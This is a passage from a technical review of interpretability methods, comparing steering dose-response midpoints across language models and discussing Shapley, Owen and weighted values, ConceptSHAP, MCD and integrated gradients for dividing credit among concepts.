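| Qwen2.5-7B, away from refusal | 0.87–2.61 | 17.0 | 6.2 | −1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, towards refusal | 0.84–10.05 | 33.0 | 20.6 | −0.47 |
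| Gemma-3-12B, towards refusal | – | 2,320 | 1,434 | −0.48 |

Two cases can have almost the same ratio even when the agent setting had opposite effects on them. The ratio was 1.00 for Llama at a dose of 9 and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B steered towards refusal at a dose of 53, but the agent setting had raised the dose that Llama needed and lowered the dose that Qwen needed. At high doses, both curves are near their plateaus, so the ratio approaches 1 and no longer measures differences in potency.

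Pinto therefore compares midpoints. A midpoint comes from the whole curve, so it doesn't depend on one chosen dose, but it requires enough doses. Pinto fitted a curve only if there were at least five doses, the highest was at least four times the lowest, and the midpoint fell between those two.

The log ratio is useful because each model has its own unit of dose. Gemma's midpoint fell by 886 units and that of Qwen2.5-7B, steered towards refusal, fell by 12, but each fell to about 62 per cent of its value in chat.

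Pinto also set a ceiling on the doses at which a midpoint counts. The ceiling is the first dose, beyond the one where the two settings differ most, at which the steering vector separates them no better than random vectors of the same length. Two more cases failed this test. In one, the midpoints barely differed between settings. The other, OLMo-2-7B steered towards refusal, appeared to have the largest upward shift in any model, but this was an artefact of the curve fit. In the agent setting, its response rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where only two of 200 answers were coherent. A logistic function can't rise and then fall, so the fitted curve sloped downwards, with its midpoint at 37, compared with 17 in chat. The points where the response first crossed the halfway mark instead gave a downward shift of 3.6. Pinto excluded the case and doesn't treat either number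 as correct.

The direction of the remaining shifts is better supported than their size. Fitting other S-shaped functions changed some shifts by a factor of up to three. The only clear upward shift, in Llama, stayed positive when Pinto left out the doses at and above the ceiling, but its confidence interval then included zero.

Pinto compared settings, not concepts, so applying the results to concepts is an inference. The problem with ratios also applies to concepts, because it follows from the shape of the curves. In the example with A and B, the ratio of effects goes from 0.14 to 1.70 as the dose rises. The solution applies only partly to concepts.

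### Why EC50s need a common dose unit

Pinto's log ratio works because both midpoints belong to the same vector in the same model, so doubling the vector's length would halve both midpoints and leave their ratio unchanged. Two concepts have separate vectors, and an experimenter can change the length of one without changing the other. If A's vector were four times as long, the same pushes would need multipliers a quarter as large. A's EC50 would fall from 8 to 2, and A would rank above B at every dose, although the model hadn't changed. Taking logarithms doesn't help, because the change in length would still shift the difference between the two logarithms.

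Giving every vector a length of 1 doesn't make doses comparable between models. Kelkar and colleagues did this and still needed a multiplier of 2,000 in Gemma 2 27B, compared with 200 in Qwen 3 32B, because Gemma's representations are longer at the layer they steered. Pinto tried to correct for this by dividing each chat midpoint by the average length of that model's representations. The ratio of the highest midpoint to the lowest fell from 479 to 22, and five of the six midpoints were then within a factor of 2.7 of each other.

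Dividing by the average length of the representations doesn't help compare two concepts at the same layer of the same model. Both EC50s are divided by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. The comparison still requires assuming that equal distances in different directions are equal doses.

The steerability slope implicitly uses a different unit. Its vectors keep their original length, so a multiplier of 1 moves the representation by the distance between the averages for matching and non-matching answers. This unit has a clear meaning for every behaviour, but its size varies. If the differences between matching and non-matching answers point in different directions across a behaviour's examples, their average is a short vector. That behaviour may then score low partly because it receives less steering.

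Partial erasure has the most natural unit of dose, since a dose of 0.5 removes half of the concept's component, whatever its length. Both concepts' curves also end at a dose of 1, where the whole component is removed. But the comparison is fair only if the chosen directions capture both concepts equally well.

One can also avoid needing a dose unit by plotting the effect against the damage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the multiplier that maximises the concept's presence while keeping the rise in loss below a fixed limit. One could apply the same limit to several concepts and rank them by the largest effect each can reach within it. Suppose the limit allows a dose of 10 for A and 3 for B. The effects are then 0.55 and 0.35, so A ranks first. Doubling the length of A's vector would halve both its EC50 and the dose at which it reaches the limit, so its effect at the limit would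 still be 0.55.

The order can change with the limit, as it does with the dose. This ranking is also better suited to steering than to studying what the model relies on. If the model uses a concept for many purposes, pushing on it may raise the loss quickly, and the concept could then rank low because the model depends on it so much.

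## Do axioms for dividing credit give a single fair ranking?

Axioms can single out one way to divide credit among concepts, but the result still depends on how the experimenter lists the concepts and which edits erase them. Listing one concept as two can change its total share even though the model stays the same. The usual axioms also leave out the size of an intervention, so a concept can get a larger share just because its edit was larger.

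### Erasure as a cooperative game

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players, N, and a function v that gives the worth of every group of players. For erasure, the players are concepts, and v(S) is the performance the model loses when the experimenter erases all the concepts in group S together. Erasing nothing costs nothing, so v(∅) = 0. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides the total loss v(N) among the concepts. It is the only division that satisfies four axioms:

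- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two concepts get equal shares if they add the same loss to every group that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a concept that adds no loss to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if we add two measures of loss, such as the losses on two tests, each concept's share of the sum is the sum of its two shares.

With n concepts, the share of concept i is

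φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the extra loss from erasing i once the concepts in S have gone. The first is the probability that exactly those concepts come before i in a random order. A concept's share is therefore its average extra loss over all possible orders of erasure.

An exact calculation needs the loss for every group, so n concepts take 2ⁿ measurements, which is 64 for six concepts and more than a million for 20. Sampling answers from a language model also makes the measurements random, and Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, analyse when this randomness breaks the Shapley guarantees. For example, if the experimenter samples new answers each time a group appears in the formula, the shares may not add up to v(N). Measuring each group once and reusing the result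 restores efficiency, and measuring probabilities instead of sampled answers avoids the randomness.

The Shapley value is the same whether the experimenter erases concepts from an intact model or restores them to a model that has lost them all. This is an advantage over testing concepts one at a time. In experiments by Rozanova and colleagues, two features seemed irrelevant when INLP erased them but mattered when restored to a nearly empty representation. The Shapley value averages over both situations.

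The Shapley value does not correct for the size of an intervention, because its only input is v. If there is only one concept, the efficiency axiom gives it the whole loss. Dependency labels in BERT would therefore get 87.1 points if INLP erased them and 7.3 if LEACE did, and both results satisfy all four axioms. The experimenter could first correct each group's loss by subtracting the loss that a random control matched to that group's edit causes. By additivity, this gives the same result as subtracting the control's Shapley shares at the end. But this correction fails for very large edits, as it does when concepts are tested one at a time.

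Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, had to add a correction for size that no Shapley axiom calls for. They used an approximate Shapley value to score visual concepts, each a cluster of similar image segments. To check the scores, they removed all of a concept's segments and measured the drop in an image classifier's output. They then divided this drop by the number of segments, because some concepts had more than others.

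### ConceptSHAP

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the Shapley value to concepts inside neural networks and named the result ConceptSHAP. Their game measures what the model can do with a group of concepts, not what it loses without them. Each concept is a direction in one layer. For a given group, they keep only the scores that say how strongly each part of the input points in those directions. They train a small network to turn the scores back into a full representation, which they pass to the rest of the model. The group's completeness score is

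η = (accuracy from the concept scores − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

A score of 0 means the concepts don't help, and a score of 1 means they are enough to reach the model's original accuracy. The score differs from the completeness of an intervention, which measures how thoroughly an edit changed its target.

The completeness score can detect concepts that matter only in combination. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that checks whether an odd number of m concepts are present. Each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. If even one concept is unknown, the answer can only be guessed, so every incomplete group scores 0 and the full set scores 1. By symmetry, each concept gets a share of 1/m.

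In a test on film reviews, researchers found four concepts in a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy. They added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every review and measured the classifier's average prediction. Before the addition, the average was 0.516 on a scale from negative to positive.

| Concept | Some frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Prediction with added phrases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
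| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| 3 | like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

ConceptSHAP ranks concept 2 first and concept 4 last. Ranking by the effect of the added phrases puts concept 1 first and concept 4 second. Yeh and colleagues suggest that concept 2 gets more credit than concept 1 because it helps detect mildly negative reviews that concept 1 misses. The shares add up to 0.90, but efficiency requires them to add up to 0.97, the completeness score of the four concepts together. The gap may come from estimation error, since each group's score depends on how well the small network was trained.

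In the *LIBERTy* benchmark, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) found that ConceptSHAP was poor at ranking concepts by their causal effects. They had GPT-4o write texts from lists of concept values, such as a nurse's age and department. They then changed one value, let the change affect any concepts that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again. The resulting change in a model's prediction gave the concept's causal effect. They scored each method by the share of concept pairs it ordered correctly, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

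| Task | ConceptSHAP | Best method overall |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting workplace violence | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Diagnosing a disease | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Rating job applicants | 0.45 | 0.85 |

These are averages over the three models on which Toker and colleagues tested both methods. The better method estimates a concept's effect by comparing each text with similar texts in which the concept has the other value. LEACE, which they used only for diagnosis, scored 0.62.

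ConceptSHAP's low scores don't show that the Shapley axioms are wrong. ConceptSHAP divides up the accuracy that a set of directions preserves, while the benchmark measures how far predictions move when the text changes. Dividing that accuracy fairly doesn't necessarily rank concepts correctly by their effect on predictions. The directions, which came from separately trained linear classifiers, may also have been poor.

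### One concept or two?

Suppose a model loses 12 points of accuracy only if the experimenter erases both concepts A and B. As in the earlier example of two interchangeable concepts, each gets credit for 6 points of the loss.

If B is instead listed as two parts, B₁ and B₂, and the model can still use B until both are removed, the damage occurs only when the last of the three players is removed. Each player is last in a third of the possible orders, so each gets 4 points. B's total is now 8, twice A's, although only the list of labels has changed.

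Splitting B can also lower its total. If losing either part is as bad as losing all of B, removing A causes all the damage unless A is removed first, which happens in a third of the orders.

| Labels for B | Share of A | Total share of B |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 6 | 6 |
| Two parts, and both must go | 4 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Two parts, and losing either is enough | 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

These shifts occur only because A and B interact. If erasing B always had the same effect, whether or not A had been erased, the credit given to B's parts would add up to that effect however B was split.

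Adding an overlapping label also changes how credit is divided. In the 2025 re-run of the BERT experiment, erasing fine part-of-speech tags with mean projection lowered performance by 28.7 points, and erasing coarse tags lowered it by 7.3. Fine tags determine coarse ones, so erasing both should do no more damage than erasing the fine tags alone. If only the fine tags are listed, they get credit for all 28.7 points. If the coarse tags are listed too, they account for 7.3 points when erased first and none when erased second. Averaging the two orders gives the coarse tags 3.65 points and reduces the fine tags' share to 25.05.

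Researchers who find concepts automatically have to decide when two directions count as one concept. For a classifier of animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues began with 70 concept vectors and removed one of any pair whose dot product was above 0.95, which left 53. A higher threshold could have left more near-copies on the list and changed the concepts' shares of the credit.

### The Owen value

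The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, prevents such splits from changing a concept's total if the experimenter says which parts belong together. It applies the Shapley value twice, first to divide the total among groups and then to divide each group's share among its members (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008, *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*).

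In the example, A forms one group and B₁ and B₂ form the other. Each group gets 6 points, and B₁ and B₂ then get 3 each. The result is the same whether B₁ and B₂ must both be removed or removing either is enough.

*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such measures, gives the general formula:

ωᵢ = Σ [r! (m − 1 − r)! / m!] · [t! (s − 1 − t)! / s!] · [v(Q ∪ T ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ T)]

Here m is the number of groups and s is the number of members in i's own group. Q contains all the members of r other groups, because other groups join only as a whole, and T contains t other members of i's group. The sum runs over every possible Q and T. When both parts of B must be removed, B₁ adds a loss only if A and B₂ have already been removed. Both weights are then 1/2, so B₁ gets a share of 1/2 × 1/2 × 12 = 3.

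In general, the Owen values of a group's members add up to the Shapley value the group would have as a single player. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses this property to divide an event's importance among its features. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) uses the Owen value to treat past load, an input with separate values for seven days, as one player alongside the other inputs.

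The choice of groups can still decide the ranking. If A and B₁ form one group and B₂ the other, A and B₁ get 3 points each and B₂ gets 6. A's share is therefore 3, 4 or 6, depending on whether we group it with B₁, treat all three concepts separately, or group B₁ with B₂. For real concepts, the right grouping may be unclear. Verb tense, for example, could belong with part of speech or with other information about time.

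Game theorists also disagree about whether groups of different sizes should count equally. B₁ and B₂ get 8 points in total as separate players but only 6 as a group. This is an example of the Harsanyi paradox, in which players lose by forming a group. That seems unfair to people who bargain together, but it is appropriate if a concept's total shouldn't depend on how many labels it has. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga compare the Owen value with two alternatives that weight each group by its size, both of which would give A 4 points and B 8. They derive each of the three values from its own set of axioms, so axioms can support giving B either the same credit as A or twice as much.

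### Could rank or class count justify weights?

Weighted Shapley values let the experimenter give some players more credit than others. If a loss occurs only when every player in a group has been removed, those players share it in proportion to their weights. In the example with A and B, weights of 1 and 2 give shares of 4 and 8. Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On weighted Shapley values*, replaced the symmetry axiom with weaker requirements and proved that only weighted Shapley values satisfy the resulting axioms. But they point out that "no recommendation of the weights is implied by the axioms". They suggest basing weights on bargaining ability, patience or past experience, and concepts have none of these.

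Group size is another possible basis for the weights. According to Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, Kalai and Samet also proved that if a group's members can achieve nothing unless they are all present, the groups' total Shapley shares equal the weighted shares with group sizes as weights. The split in which both parts of B must be removed is one example.

We can apply the same reasoning to rank by treating each dimension as a player. Suppose that A has one dimension and B has 44, the most that a minimal linear erasure of 45 tags can need, and that erasing both still costs 12 points. The shares then depend on how the damage builds up:

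- If B keeps working until its last dimension has gone, B gets 11.73 points and A gets 0.27.
- If removing any one of B's dimensions is as bad as removing them all, A gets 11.73 and B gets 0.27.
- If the damage grows in proportion to the number of B's dimensions removed, both get 6.

Rank is therefore a justified weight only in the first case. An experimenter can check whether that case holds by erasing A and then removing B's dimensions one at a time. Class count is harder to justify because meaningless labels, as in the earlier coin-toss example, can raise it and so give B more credit.

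Unequal weights also make the result depend on whether the experimenter erases concepts or restores them. A weighted Shapley value is an average over random orders in which concepts with larger weights tend to come later. With weights of 1 for A and 2 for B, B comes second in two-thirds of the orders. During erasure, all 12 points are lost when the second concept is erased, so B gets 8 points and A gets 4. During restoration, all 12 points return when the first concept is restored, so A gets 8 and B gets 4. Kalai and Samet treat these as two separate families of values, one suited to sharing revenue and the other to sharing costs. The two families agree when all the weights are equal.

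### Erasing overlapping concepts together

All of these values require v(S) to be a single number for each group. But if two concepts' directions are not at right angles, erasing both can give different results depending on the order.

Suppose the difference between A's two class means is (1, 0) and the difference between B's is (1, 1). For each concept, the experimenter fits an orthogonal projection to the original representations. The table shows how the two edits change both differences.

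| | Original | After the first edit | After the second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference for A, erasing A then B | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Difference for B, erasing A then B | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| Difference for A, erasing B then A | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5) |
| Difference for B, erasing B then A | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Whichever concept is edited second is still readable at the end, because the first edit turns its difference in a new direction that the second edit doesn't fully remove. The two orders may therefore cause different losses, and v({A, B}) has no single value.

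Refitting the second edit to the first edit's output solves this problem for orthogonal projections that remove the class-mean differences, because both orders then remove the same two dimensions. LEACE also gives the same final representations in either order when refitted on the same data. INLP may give different results in each order, because how much it removes depends on the representations it starts with.

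A simpler solution is to erase both concepts at once. The experimenter gives each token a row of labels, with one column for each class of A and each class of B, then fits a single erasure to all the columns. The edit removes the dimensions that the two sets of class-mean differences jointly span. The order of the columns doesn't matter, and a dimension that both concepts share counts only once.

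Joint erasure can still leave combinations of concepts readable. Suppose one coordinate is 1 for singular nouns and plural verbs and −1 for plural nouns and singular verbs, with all four equally common. Its average is 0 for singular words, plural words, nouns and verbs, so joint erasure doesn't change it. A linear probe could then use it to distinguish singular nouns from plural nouns.

To prevent this, the experimenter can treat each combination as a class, but that may require a much larger edit. Jointly erasing two concepts with j and k classes requires removing at most j + k − 2 dimensions, or at most jk − 1 if every combination is a class. For 45 part-of-speech tags and 41 dependency labels, these limits are 84 and 1,844. BERT's representations have 768 dimensions. Many combinations never occur, but the two definitions of v({A, B}) could still differ greatly in edit size.

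### Dividing an output instead of a loss

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff, 2023) divides an image classifier's output directly among concepts, without erasing groups of them. Each concept can occupy a subspace with any number of dimensions. In many such classifiers, the logit for a class is φ · w + b, where φ is the last hidden layer's representation, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. MCD splits φ into one part for each concept, plus a remainder at right angles to all of them. A concept's relevance is the dot product of its part with w. The relevances, including the remainder's, add up to the logit minus b. If a concept's subspace is split in two, the relevances of the two pieces add up to the concept's original relevance.

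A concept's relevance can still depend on which other concepts are on the list. Suppose φ is (4, 2) and w is (1, 1), so there are 6 units to divide. If A lies along (1, 0) and is the only concept, its part is (4, 0) and its relevance is 4. If we add B along (1, 1), the parts become (2, 0) for A and (2, 2) for B, so A's relevance falls to 2 and B's is 4.

Vielhaben and colleagues also tested a version that adds concepts one at a time and rotates each new concept at right angles to the earlier ones, so any overlap stays with the earlier ones. When they blanked out parts of images in order of relevance, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept. They concluded that requiring right angles made the concepts less faithful to the model.

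Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, can divide a nonlinear output. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input or representation x. The attribution of coordinate i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

where f is the output. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), much as Shapley shares add up to v(N). To apply this to concepts, we can use the representation with all the listed concepts erased as the baseline and add up the contributions along each concept's part of the difference.

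A concept's total then doesn't depend on how many parts we divide it into, because the line passes through the same representations, but it does depend on the loss at partial erasure. Let a and b be the fractions of A and B erased, and suppose the loss is 12ab. A and B each get 6 points. If the loss is 12ab³ instead, A gets 3 and B gets 9. In both cases, fully erasing either concept alone adds no loss and fully erasing both adds 12 points, so the Shapley value would still give 6 to each.

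### Axioms that score each concept separately

*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms for scoring a concept without dividing credit. The score is computed from a set of examples, each with the model's prediction (1 or −1) and the concept's value (from −1 to 1). Linearity requires the score to be a sum over examples. Recursivity requires the score to stay the same if we replace one example with two that have the same prediction and concept value, and whose probabilities add up to the original's. Similarity requires the score to be higher when the concept's value is closer to the prediction.

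Recursivity applies to splitting examples, not concepts. The method scores A independently of B, so splitting B can't affect A's score, but the method gives no rule for combining the scores of B's parts. It also doesn't involve intervening on the model, so a concept the model doesn't use can score highly just because it correlates with the model's predictions.

These axioms also allow several rankings. Feng and colleagues propose three scores. One is the concept's average value when the prediction is positive, which they associate with necessity. Another is the average prediction when the concept is present, which they associate with sufficiency. For a model that detects Persian cats, belonging to the cat family is necessary but not sufficient, so it should rank higher by the first score than by the second. They also show that, for yes-or-no concepts and predictions, the main term of Yeh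 and colleagues' completeness score measures sufficiency.

### Changing the units

A fair ranking should arguably stay the same if we change the units of a representation's coordinates. For example, we could multiply one coordinate by ten everywhere and adjust the model's weights so that its predictions don't change.

| Method | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Shapley or Owen value with LEACE | None |
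| Shapley or Owen value with orthogonal projection | Can change them, because directions at right angles may no longer be so |
| ConceptSHAP | Can change them, because it gives every vector a length of 1 |
| MCD relevance for one input | None if the concepts cover the whole space, but the remainder can otherwise change |
| Integrated gradients | None for the same baseline, because changes in distance and gradient cancel out |
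| Feng and colleagues' scores | None for yes-or-no labels, but graded values depend on how we scale them |

MCD's measure of overall importance is more sensitive to units than its measure of relevance for a single input. It depends on the share of w's squared length that lies in each concept's subspace. If w is (3, 4) and each coordinate is a separate concept, the shares are 36 and 64 per cent. Multiplying the second coordinate by ten reduces its weight to 0.4, and the shares become 98 and 2 per cent.

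Even methods that pass this test may not predict causal effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained probes to predict the sentiment of film reviews from sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small. They used integrated gradients and SHAP (a family of methods based on the Shapley value) to divide each probe's output among the features. They then steered 116 features one at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful".

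For a linear probe, the two methods give identical scores, since both multiply each feature's distance from its baseline by its weight. Their ranking of the features had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the steering effects. For a small nonlinear probe, the correlation was 0.28 for both methods. Neither method reliably predicted which way a feature would push GPT-2. The methods agreed with each other much more closely than with the steering effects, so Xie and Al-Moubayed warn against treating their agreement as evidence that they are right.

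The correlations were probably weak partly because the methods divided credit for a probe's output, while steering changed GPT-2's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed also scaled the size of each steering push to the feature's typical activation, so the effects they used as a standard already depended on a choice of units.
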